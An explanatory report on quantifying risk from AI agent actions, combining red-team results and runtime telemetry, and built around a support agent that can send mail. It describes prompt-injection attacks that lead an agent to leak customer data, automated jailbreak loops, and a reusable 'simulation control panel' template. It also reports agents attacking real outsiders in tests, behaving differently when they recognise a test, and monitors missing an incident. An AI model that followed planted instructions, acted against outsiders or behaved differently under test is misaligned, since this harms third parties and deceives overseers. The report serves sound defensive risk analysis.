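# Using red-team results and runtime telemetry to improve risk estimates for AI agent actions

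## What is a decomposed risk model for an agent's actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by calling tools that send mail, run code, move money, delete records or otherwise act on other systems. An action is one tool call, together with its arguments and its effect. A run is one task from start to finish, and it usually contains many actions. An agent handling a complaint might take four actions in one run: read the customer's message, look up the order, issue a refund and write back.

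A decomposed risk model estimates several factors separately and computes the risk of an agent's action from them. An agent's mistakes can do damage before anyone has read its final answer, so organisations that deploy agents want to know how likely a given kind of action is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Some of the evidence comes from red teaming, in which people or automated attackers deliberately try to make a system fail. Some comes from runtime telemetry, the records of tool calls, results, approvals, blocks and alerts that a deployed agent leaves as it works. Red teaming produces many failures, but under conditions that the testers chose. Telemetry covers real use, where failures are rare and some leave no trace. Estimating the factors separately lets organisations use either kind of evidence to correct the factor it bears on without changing the others.

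### The trouble with a single score

In engineering, risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. An event with a 1% chance of costing $10,000 has an expected loss of $100. Software assessments often reduce this further, to a rating such as "high" or 7 out of 10.

Suppose a company rates the risk of its agent's outgoing mail at 7 out of 10, assuming that its mail filter lets through a fifth of harmful messages. A red team then finds that the filter lets through half. The rating should go up, but the company can't tell by how much unless it knows what share of the 7 came from the filter. It has the same problem when it cuts the number of customer records the agent can open, which should lower the rating.

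*MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling attacks on agentic systems, partly separates the factors that make up risk. It rates likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high and combines them using a fixed table, both for attacks and for failures with no attacker. These ratings may well be enough for deciding what to fix first. But if a filter's miss rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the likelihood rating can stay the same, leaving the final rating unchanged.

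### A support agent that can send mail

Consider a company whose support agent reads mail from customers, looks up their records and can send mail to outside addresses. An attacker writes in, posing as a customer, and hides in the message an instruction to forward other customers' data to an address that the attacker controls. Security researchers call this prompt injection: the agent should treat the text as something to read, and instead treats it as a command. If the agent complies and nothing stops the mail, the data leaks. Four factors describe the path, here with illustrative values:

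- **Exposure** is how often, per run, the agent meets a message with planted instructions: 1 run in 5,000.
- **Attempt rate** is the probability that the agent, having met such a message, tries to send the data: 0.08.
- **Miss rate** is the probability that the safeguards fail to stop the mail, given that the agent tries to send it: 0.2.
- **Severity** is the average cost of a leak that goes through: $40,000.

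Risk per run = exposure × attempt rate × miss rate × severity

The first three factors multiply to 0.0000032, or 3.2 leaks in a million runs. Multiplying by $40,000 gives an expected loss of about 13 cents a run. At a million runs a year, that comes to an expected 3.2 leaks and $128,000 in losses. The red team's finding about the filter changes only the miss rate, from 0.2 to 0.5, which raises the expected annual figures to 8 leaks and $320,000.

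The multiplication is exact as long as each factor is conditional on the ones before it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, sets out an identity of the same kind, in which expected loss equals the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm after controls have acted, times the average severity of that harm. Srivastava calls this an identity, not a forecasting model, and nobody has yet validated the method empirically.

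The conditions are easy to overlook when the numbers come from different sources. The miss rate applies to the mails that this agent would actually try to send. If the agent ignores clumsy injections and follows only well-disguised ones, the relevant miss rate is the filter's rate on mails that well-disguised injections produce. A filter test with clumsy injections measures a different rate, which does not belong in the product no matter how many trials the test included.

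Severity is also an average, so rare, very large losses can be hard to see in it. A mean of $40,000 could describe leaks that all cost about that much, or a mix in which 99 leaks in 100 cost $10,000 and the remaining one costs just over $3 million. In the second case, at 3.2 leaks a year, the company would have a $3 million leak about once in thirty years, which could not be inferred from the expected loss of $128,000 a year. Srivastava therefore wants at least one severe-but-plausible scenario recorded alongside the expected loss for every high-consequence harm. That seems right for any loss a company could not absorb.

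Data can also leak without an attacker. The agent may have two customers with similar names open and attach the wrong one's records to a reply. This error path needs its own factors. Suppose the agent faces a confusable pair in 1 run in 100, picks the wrong record in 1 such case in 2,000, and the safeguards miss 60% of these emails because a polite reply to a real customer looks normal. That makes 3 leaks in a million runs. If each costs $1,500, because only one customer sees one other customer's data, the error path adds $4,500 a year. It nearly doubles the number of leaks, from 3.2 to 6.2, but raises the expected loss by less than 4%.

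The two paths need separate estimates. A better defence against planted instructions does nothing for mixed-up records, and a count of leaks that combined both causes would imply an average severity that fits neither. Srivastava separates misuse from failure for similar reasons, and adds a third category for harm from behaviour that meets every specification, which involves no failure probability. How often people attack depends on the system and its controls, so a measured misuse rate holds only for the version and the level of attacking effort under which it was measured. Expected losses from separate paths can be added together, but if one leak could fall under two paths, the sum counts it twice and is best read as an upper bound.

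Risk estimates also need a stated unit. The support agent's figures are per run, while other models use risk per action or per step. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) connects the units with a standard formula. If each step independently carries the same probability h of a harmful action, the probability of at least one over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. A probability of 1 in 1,000 per step therefore becomes 4.9% over fifty steps. An agent that works longer on its own carries more risk per run, even if it behaves no worse at any step.

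### A published model, term by term

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, propose a set of rules that a company's software applies before an agent's action goes ahead. Part of the proposal is a formula for the risk of a single action in a given state and context:

Risk of an action = sum over threat classes of (likelihood × weighted impact × residual exposure)

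A threat class is a category such as memory poisoning or tool misuse. The likelihood is the probability that the threat is relevant to this action or materialises. It depends on features of the action, such as the type of tool, the class of data, the caller's role and whether the action has effects outside the system. The support agent's average likelihood over all runs corresponds to exposure times attempt rate, or 0.000016. The likelihood would be far higher for an email the agent is about to send just after reading a planted instruction.

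Impact is a list of scores for categories such as confidentiality, integrity, availability, privacy, compliance and business impact. The company multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If a leak scores 10 on confidentiality and 5 on compliance, and the company values a confidentiality point at $3,000 and a compliance point at $2,000, the weighted impact is $40,000. The company must choose the weights based on what matters to it, because neither red teaming nor telemetry can determine them.

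Residual exposure is the share of the threat that remains after the controls have acted. Each active control has an estimated effectiveness between 0 and 1, and the formula multiplies together what each one lets through:

Residual exposure = (1 − effectiveness of control 1) × (1 − effectiveness of control 2) × …

Suppose the support agent has a mail filter that stops 60% of harmful mails and a reviewer who stops 50% of those that get through. The residual exposure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the miss rate in the worked example. The formula then gives 0.000016 × $40,000 × 0.2, or about 13 cents a run, as before.

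"Exposure" has different meanings in different risk models, so anyone who carries a number from one model to another under that name may put it in the wrong place. In the support agent's model, it means how often the dangerous situation arises. Tripathi and colleagues use it to mean what gets past the controls. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* uses it in a third sense, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by severity and by "blast radius", the exposure that an action can reach, counted in records, accounts, systems or dollars.

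Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) divide the risk another way in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*. They multiply a threat's frequency by its reachability, exploitability, severity and potential for amplification, then divide by the effectiveness of the controls. They define effectiveness as the probability of catastrophe under a baseline policy divided by the probability under the controls in question, so a value of 5 is equivalent to a miss rate of 0.2 measured against no controls. The resulting scores are not in money, and they advise readers to use them only for comparison. A warehouse robot in one of their examples scores 2,563,283. Such a score is of little use for setting a budget or checking a prediction against a year's incidents.

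In Tripathi and colleagues' approach, fixed rules determine which actions the agent may take. The risk estimate is used only to rank the permitted actions and set thresholds for human review, so a bad estimate cannot authorise a forbidden action. They describe the risk model as a "calibration layer" that starts from threat modelling and improves as incidents and red-team results come in, for instance through a beta-binomial update of the likelihood.

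The experiment tested the rules but not the formula. On a workload of 1,936 events, 842 of them unsafe, the software intervened in 798 of the unsafe ones (94.8%). In 121 of those 798 cases, the intervention was a request for human approval, so the final outcome would depend on the person who received it. The rate also varied with the kind of action. The software intervened in 126 of 133 cases where an injected prompt triggered a blocked tool (a miss rate of roughly 5%), but in only 34 of 43 attempts to escape a sandbox or reach the network (roughly 21%). This difference is a fair reason to keep a separate miss rate for each kind of action.

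### When two safeguards miss the same thing

Multiplying the shares of harmful emails that each control lets through is correct only if the controls fail independently, meaning that a harmful email that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the reviewer. This is a strong assumption, because an email that looks like routine business may well get past both.

The support agent's filter has a miss rate of 0.4, and the reviewer has a miss rate of 0.5. If the reviewer misses every mail that the filter misses, the joint miss rate is 0.4 rather than the 0.2 that independence would give, and the company should expect 6.4 leaks and a loss of $256,000 a year. If instead each catches everything the other misses, nothing leaks along this path. The separate miss rates are the same in both cases. In general, as Srivastava sets out, the joint miss rate of two controls is at most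 the lower of their separate miss rates, and at least the sum of those rates minus one, or zero if that is negative. For miss rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the range is 0 to 0.1, while independence would give 0.02.

The assumption that safeguards fail independently matters more the better each safeguard looks on its own. Two safeguards that each miss 1 case in 100 would both miss the same case 1 time in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but could do so as often as 1 time in 100 if they were not.

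*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the effect on gates for agent actions. The gates were language models acting as judges and a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the test material included 560 actions that a gate should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2% (29 actions), nearly five times as many. By contrast, the rule layer and one judge, with separate miss rates of 13.4% and 10.5%, jointly missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by independence.

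So the assumption can hold, at least for safeguards that work in different ways. However, no attacker adapted to the gates during Yang's test, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The figures also count an escalation to a human as a catch. Yang could not establish why the judges' misses overlap. Hard cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how one measures difficulty and defines a miss.

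For the risk estimate, the cause of shared misses matters less than how often both safeguards miss the same case. This joint rate is the first safeguard's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the cases the first one missed. In Yang's data, the first judge missed 10.5% of cases and the second missed about half of those, which gives the observed joint rate of 5.2%. Reliability engineers call such shared failures common-cause failures. Karim and colleagues warn that overlapping controls need a joint model to avoid counting the same protection twice. If the safeguards have not been tested together, the joint miss rate should be given as a range.

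### Fault trees, event trees and FAIR

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of splitting a rare disaster into more common events to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which made the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. Serious reactor accidents were too rare to count, so analysts estimated how often events such as a pipe breaking or a pump failing to start would occur, and combined those figures. Critics disputed the study's assumptions and calculations for years, but later reactor studies kept the approach.

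A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR. For the support agent, the outcome is "customer data reaches an outsider". It can happen through the attack path OR the error path, and the attack path requires the planted instruction AND the agent's attempt AND the safeguards' miss. An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, here the arrival of the planted instruction, and branches at each point where things can go well or badly. Multiplying exposure, attempt rate and miss rate gives the probability of the one branch on which everything goes badly. The other branches are also useful, because telemetry can record outcomes such as an attempt that the filter blocked.

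The most similar model in cybersecurity is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which divides risk into the frequency of threat events, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. For the support agent, vulnerability would combine the attempt rate with the miss rate. FAIR gives each factor a probability distribution instead of a single number. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws values from these distributions and computes the loss each time, which produces a distribution of possible losses.

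Classical methods fit agents imperfectly. Jackson and colleagues point out that these methods assume analysts can name the ways a system fails in advance, which is far harder for a system that works in an open-ended environment. They also observe that most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". The number of pairs that might be correlated rises from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten, which is a good argument for having few factors. The support agent's four factors make six pairs, few enough for someone to think about each.

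### Which evidence bears on which factor

Jackson and colleagues sort the inputs to risk models into experimental data, historical data and expert judgement. Red-team results are experimental and telemetry is historical, and neither covers all four factors. Testers who plant an instruction in every trial don't learn how often attackers do so. Even a log of thousands of blocked emails doesn't show how many harmful ones went out unnoticed. For the support agent, the evidence divides roughly as follows.

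| Factor | Red-team results | Runtime telemetry | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Almost none, because the testers create the dangerous situation | The main source, as far as the company can recognise planted instructions in its logs | Incident reports from other companies; expert judgement about attackers |
| Attempt rate | The main source: the share of planted instructions on which the agent acts | Real attempts, including blocked ones, though usually few | Results for similar agents |
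| Miss rate | A main source, if the testers run the safeguards together and record every attempt | Blocks are visible; misses appear only through complaints, audits or later checks | Tests of each safeguard alone, which give only a range for the joint rate |
| Severity | How many records a successful attack could reach | How many records and recipients a real leak involved | Legal, notification and compensation costs; expert judgement |
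| Error path, all factors | Little from attacks; ordinary test tasks with confusable records are more useful | How often confusable cases arise, and corrections by staff or customers | Error rates in comparable human work |

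## What does a red-team result say about risk in use?

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that worked. Suppose the company with the support agent hires a red team, which writes 500 customer messages with planted instructions and sends each to the agent once. The agent tries to email the data 40 times, and the mail filter and the reviewer together miss 8 of those emails, which go out. The red team could report a success rate of 8% (40 of 500) or 1.6% (8 of 500), depending on whether it counts attempts or leaks. In the company's risk model, the attempt rate is 8% and the miss rate is 20% (8 of 40), and multiplying them gives the 1.6%.

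Mixing up these figures leads to large errors. The company expects 200 planted messages a year (1 in 5,000 of its million runs) and 3.2 leaks from them. Using 1.6% as the attempt rate and then multiplying by the miss rate counts the safeguards twice and gives 0.64 leaks. Treating the 8% as the share of attacks that end in a leak gives 16. A red team should therefore record blocked attempts as well as leaks. Even then, the miss rate is based on only 40 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%.

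Exposure still has to come from elsewhere, since the testers planted all 500 instructions themselves.

### What the rate depends on

An attack success rate is specific to the attacks tried, the amount of effort by the attacker, the safeguards in force during the test, and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack worked).

A single red-team figure can reflect a lot of effort by the attacker. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by Hofer, Fischer and Baader, describes how the security company Snyk tests agents. A language model plays the attacker and plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a bill. A judge model scores how far the agent complied, and the attacker model revises the instruction. Before each new version, the software rewinds the agent and its environment to the same starting point. The loop ends when the judge accepts an injection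 as successful or the attacker's budget runs out, and the best version then goes into the run that counts. Someone attacking a real company can't rewind its agent and usually sees no score.

Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack success rates depend on the attacker they used, and that a stronger attacker model, a larger budget or a different system prompt could raise them. They define risk as impact times likelihood and use the attack success rate as a stand-in for likelihood. Since every test includes an attack, this doesn't account for how often agents encounter attacks in use. A company can therefore use the resulting score to rank models by how well they resist attack, but not to predict how many incidents it will have.

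### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together justify concluding that an agent has become safer when its attack success rate falls, for example from 8% to 4% after an update. The paper treats each measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and the conditions they work under. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two probabilities makes sense. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its own probability accurately.

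One of their cases concerns an earlier study that compared two jailbreaks (methods for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests) on the same Llama 2 model. The study reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It drew one response per request for Greedy Coordinate Gradient but 392 for Generation Exploitation (eight under each of 49 sampling settings), and sent the most promising of the 392 to the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses will succeed. The two rates therefore estimate different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

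Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repetition without a jailbreak. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that makes responses highly random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

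Measurement can go wrong even when the comparison makes sense. Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so complying with them showed little about safety. Judges also make mistakes, which change the measured rate as follows:

Measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it counts as successes × (1 − true rate))

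In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet one system scores 0.46 on average and the other 0.60, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

The judge's mistakes matter more when successes are rare, as they are for the support agent. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real attempts to send the data and wrongly counts 5% of other cases as attempts. A true attempt rate of 8% would then be recorded as 11.8%, and about two in five recorded successes would be false alarms. If the company knows the judge's error rates from a human-checked sample, it can calculate the true rate from the recorded one. It can often avoid the problem by having a program check the log for an email to the attacker's address. Hofer and colleagues use such checks wherever the attacker's goal leaves a trace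 in the environment, and use model judges only for questions of wording.

### One attempt and many attempts

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt on a target independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.03, the chance of at least one success is 26% in 10 attempts and 95% in 100. At the support agent's company, a single planted message has a 1.6% chance of causing a leak, so by the same formula an attacker who sends 50 has a 55% chance of causing at least one.

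The per-attempt rate applies to the number of messages, and the per-target rate to the number of attackers. If the company's 200 planted messages a year come from four attackers who send 50 each, it should still expect 3.2 leaks. Multiplying the 200 messages by the per-target rate of 55% would wrongly give 110.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but in practice they are neither. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, generated 384 attacks on a simulated application and ran each one 50 times. Many almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. Suppose that one attack in ten succeeds 30% of the time and the rest never do. The average success rate is 3%, but someone who picks an attack at random and repeats it a hundred times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least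 once, not the 95% that the formula gives. Using the average in the formula therefore overstates the chances of attackers who repeat the same attack, and it can understate the chances of those who learn from each failure and change their approach.

### Two public competitions

The largest counts of attacks on agents come from public red-teaming competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. They competed for a prize pool of $171,800 across 44 simulated scenarios, each with its own tools, rules and forbidden outcome.

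The participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, or on about 3.4% of attempts. The published headline rate is 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions. By scenario, the rate was 100%, because every model failed at least once on every target behaviour. The 100% figure depends heavily on the number of attempts, which averaged roughly 1,900 for each pairing of model and scenario. With that many attempts, at least one success is nearly certain even at a rate well below 3.4%. For the support agent, the most relevant figure may be the rate for indirect attacks, in which the attacker's instruction is in material the agent reads. These attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat.

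A successor covered only indirect attacks and added a requirement for success. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also give the user a final answer that concealed it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

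Counting only attempts that meet the concealment rule roughly halves the success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model carried out the harmful action on about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also met the rule. A company that wants an attempt rate needs the 16% figure, because leaked data does the same damage whether or not the agent mentions the leak.

These results also show that real attempts are far from independent. If each of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 had had the same 0.5% chance of success, and participants had spread them evenly across scenarios, they would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios rather than 13. The shortfall may come partly from participants concentrating on some scenarios and partly from differences in difficulty. Successful attacks also often worked in other scenarios and on other models. One template, which told the agent that it was inside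 a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant had contributed all 63 versions of it. Of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded when Dziemian and colleagues replayed them against the other models.

For a company, this means leaks may come in clusters. A company that expects 3.2 leaks in a year might have none because nobody finds a working message, or many because somebody finds one and sends it twenty times before anyone notices. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, followed by a bounty for attacks on production agents. The bounty should give rates closer to those in use.

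### A test with the safeguards off

In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described a test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had given the agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. The agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The 8.2% rate (10 of 122 runs) does not apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity in released products. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The instructions did not rule out using the open internet in this way. In the risk model's terms, AISI set exposure high and removed one of the main safeguards.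 The support agent's company can't use 8.2% as an attempt rate, because its agent does not do hacking challenges.

The figure also depends on which models AISI ran. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining 44 runs had none. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained effort by one agent. An interval that treated them as 19 separate events would be far too narrow.

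AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. But the test showed that the behaviour is possible, which is enough to add a new path to a risk model even before anyone can estimate its probability.

Later tests of similar behaviour show how strongly the rate depends on the set-up. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking challenges for AISI and measured how often a model carried an attack on outsiders through to its final stage. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic, investigating separate incidents in its own evaluations, built a simulated copy of one of them, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Both tests put Mythos 5 well above the other two models, but Opus 5's rate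 was about thirty times higher in Anthropic's test, so the ranking is much better supported than any of the individual rates.

### Red teamers look for failures

Red teamers choose attacks they expect to work and drop the ones that don't, so their success rates are higher than those in ordinary use. Unlike most real attackers, red teamers in the competition on indirect attacks could also read the conversation leading up to their injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the competition's success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as real-world attack frequencies.

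One reply is that attackers look for failures too. The attempt rate on the attack path applies only once someone has planted an instruction, so the red team should be compared with the people who plant them, not with ordinary customers. If those attackers are as skilled as the red team, the red team's rate is about right. If they have more time, or can adapt over several exchanges, which that competition did not allow, the rate may be too low. This reply doesn't apply to the error path, because how often the agent mixes up two customers with similar names has little to do with how well it resists attack.

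Recording results by type of attack allows a better correction. Suppose the red team sent 250 clumsy messages and 250 well-disguised ones, and the agent acted on 2 of the clumsy ones (0.8%) and 38 of the disguised ones (15.2%). The attempt rate in use is then 2.2% if nine in ten real attacks are clumsy, and 13.8% if nine in ten are well disguised. With a miss rate of 0.2, the company should expect 0.9 leaks a year in the first case and 5.5 in the second. The red team's overall figure of 8% reflects the even mix that the testers chose, and the company can replace that mix only with evidence from real use.

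### Agents that recognise a test

Red-team results can understate risk if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves more cautiously than it would in use. Several groups have found that models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance. It is less clear whether this ability changes how they behave.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models that mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test tend to refuse more and get higher safety scores. Hard or suspicious-looking prompts could explain this correlation, but compliance with harmful requests also changed when researchers altered the internal signals that go with recognising a test. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that such effects vary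 in size and even direction between models, and cites work in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. Because the results are so mixed, no general correction factor is available.

Some of the most recent evidence comes from the follow-up to AISI's incident, and it suggests biases in both directions. The possibility of an alignment test, one that checks for misbehaviour, came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. It came up much more often in runs of the newer Anthropic models, which also misbehaved much less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting the test.

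GPT-6 Astra took the attack to the final stage in 32% of its runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model may attack more readily when it believes its targets are imaginary, so 32% could be too high an estimate for use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and acted against them, so a model that says its targets are imaginary might not hold back when they are real.

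Monitors can also miss more incidents if they mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic found that monitors reading a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the company's own Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

A company can check its own tests for this bias. Suppose the support agent's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test in 200 of the red team's 500 trials, and that it tries to send the data in 4 of those 200 and in 36 of the other 300. The attempt rate in trials where it doesn't mention a test is 12%, which would mean 4.8 leaks a year instead of 3.2. Part of the difference may arise because clumsy messages look like tests and would fail anyway, so the company should compare trials within each type of attack. The 12% may also be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Trials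 that reuse real customer mail and the production set-up give the agent fewer cues that it is being tested, but according to Anthropic, building alignment tests that represent behaviour in deployment is still an open research problem.

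## What does runtime telemetry say about risk?

The company with the support agent can learn from its own logs how often real attackers send it planted messages, what the agent does with them, and how often the safeguards intervene. But before using the logged events in the risk model, the company has to separate planted messages from harmless ones and harmful emails from ordinary ones. This sorting accounts for most of the difficulty with telemetry.

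### The record of one run

Suppose a message about a late parcel contains a planted instruction. The agent follows it, the mail filter lets the mail through, and the reviewer stops it. A complete log of the run would contain the following.

| Step | What the log contains | Factor it informs |
|---|---|---|
| The run starts | Agent name and version, model, conversation ID, time | None directly, but it gives the number of runs behind every rate, and the version to which the rates apply |
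| The agent reads the message | Name of the tool; the message, as the tool's result | Exposure on the attack path |
| The agent looks up customers | Search terms; the records found | Severity (how many records were within reach); exposure on the error path, if two names are alike |
| The agent calls the mail tool | Recipient, text and attachments, as the call's arguments | Attempt rate |
| The filter checks the mail | Its decision, and the rule or score behind it | Miss rate |
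| The reviewer rejects the mail | The decision, who made it, how long it took | Miss rate |
| The mail tool returns | "Sent", or an error | Whether the action took effect |
| Weeks later | Any complaint or correction, linked to the run | Misses and severity |

A single telemetry field is rarely enough to estimate a risk factor. For example, an email to an unfamiliar address counts as an attempt on the attack path only if a planted instruction led to it, so the company must connect the email to the message the agent had read, which it can do with the conversation ID.

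With the values assumed so far, a year's log of a million runs would include about 200 with a planted instruction. The agent would ignore the instruction in 184 of them, the safeguards would stop the mail in 13, and data would leak in 3. Nothing in the log would distinguish these 200 runs from the rest.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

Many companies will take their log format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names and formats for software telemetry. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still labels them as in development, and had made no official release of them by 21 August. Field names may still change, so a company that compares rates from two different years should check that it counted the same thing in both.

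The versions of the conventions from before the move cover the first half of the table fairly well. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name and version, the model and the conversation. For each tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides the tool's name, an ID for the call and the type of any error. The arguments and the result are optional and off by default, because they may contain sensitive information. A company that keeps the default settings would learn that its agent had called the mail tool, but not whom the agent emailed or what it attached. The company could not estimate exposure or the attempt rate from such a log.

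Neither document lists a field for an approval or a block. A company can log a block as a custom error type, but it has to add its own field for the reviewer's decision. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that the conventions identify the software that ran, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised it to act and under what constraints. Wang mentions one useful addition, a standard event for an evaluator's scores, which could hold a detector's result for a run.

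Records can also go missing. Wang notes that a run's steps appear only if the agent's framework emits them, and OpenTelemetry (2026) warns that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The support agent's company can check for missing records by comparing the number of emails in the agent's log with the mail server's count.

### A million tool calls

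Few organisations have published telemetry from agents in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Anthropic's model Claude read each call in context and scored its risk and its autonomy from 1 to 10. Claude judged that 0.8% of the calls (about 8,000) were irreversible, 73% had a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard.

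The risk score is closer to severity than to risk as defined here. A score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a score of 10 means it could cause substantial harm. The score doesn't explicitly include the chance of the action going wrong. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, for example, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, and the study contains no count of harmful outcomes.

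The 0.8% figure also doesn't carry over to any particular agent. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. If the support agent makes four calls per run and ends every run with such an email, 25% of its calls are irreversible. The overall figure is low partly because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample.

Anthropic could not link individual calls into runs. If runs averaged 20 calls, the 0.8% of calls that were irreversible could mean that 16% of runs contained an irreversible action, or far fewer if some runs contained many such actions. Sampling by call also gives long runs more weight than short ones. A later Anthropic study avoids these problems by analysing about 400,000 whole sessions, but all of them come from Claude Code, its coding agent.

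Some of the calls may not have been real actions. Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades an agent orders are executed, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were evaluations. The riskiest group of actions it lists, with an average score of 6.0, consisted of building back doors that steal API keys and disguising them as legitimate features. Anthropic also leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, which biases the data toward understating risk because a rare but dangerous use would not appear.

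The support agent's company could easily make the same mistake with its own logs. If its red team sends 500 planted messages to the live agent and nobody tags them as tests, the year's log will contain 700 planted messages instead of 200, and the company will estimate exposure at 3.5 times its true value.

Records of human involvement can also be misread. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. If a log marks automatic approvals in the same way as a reviewer's, a company will mistake them for human decisions. Interruptions also happen for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000, Claude attributed 32% to people supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. Counting every interruption as a prevented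 error would overstate how often the agent goes wrong.

### OpenAI's monitoring counts

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert.

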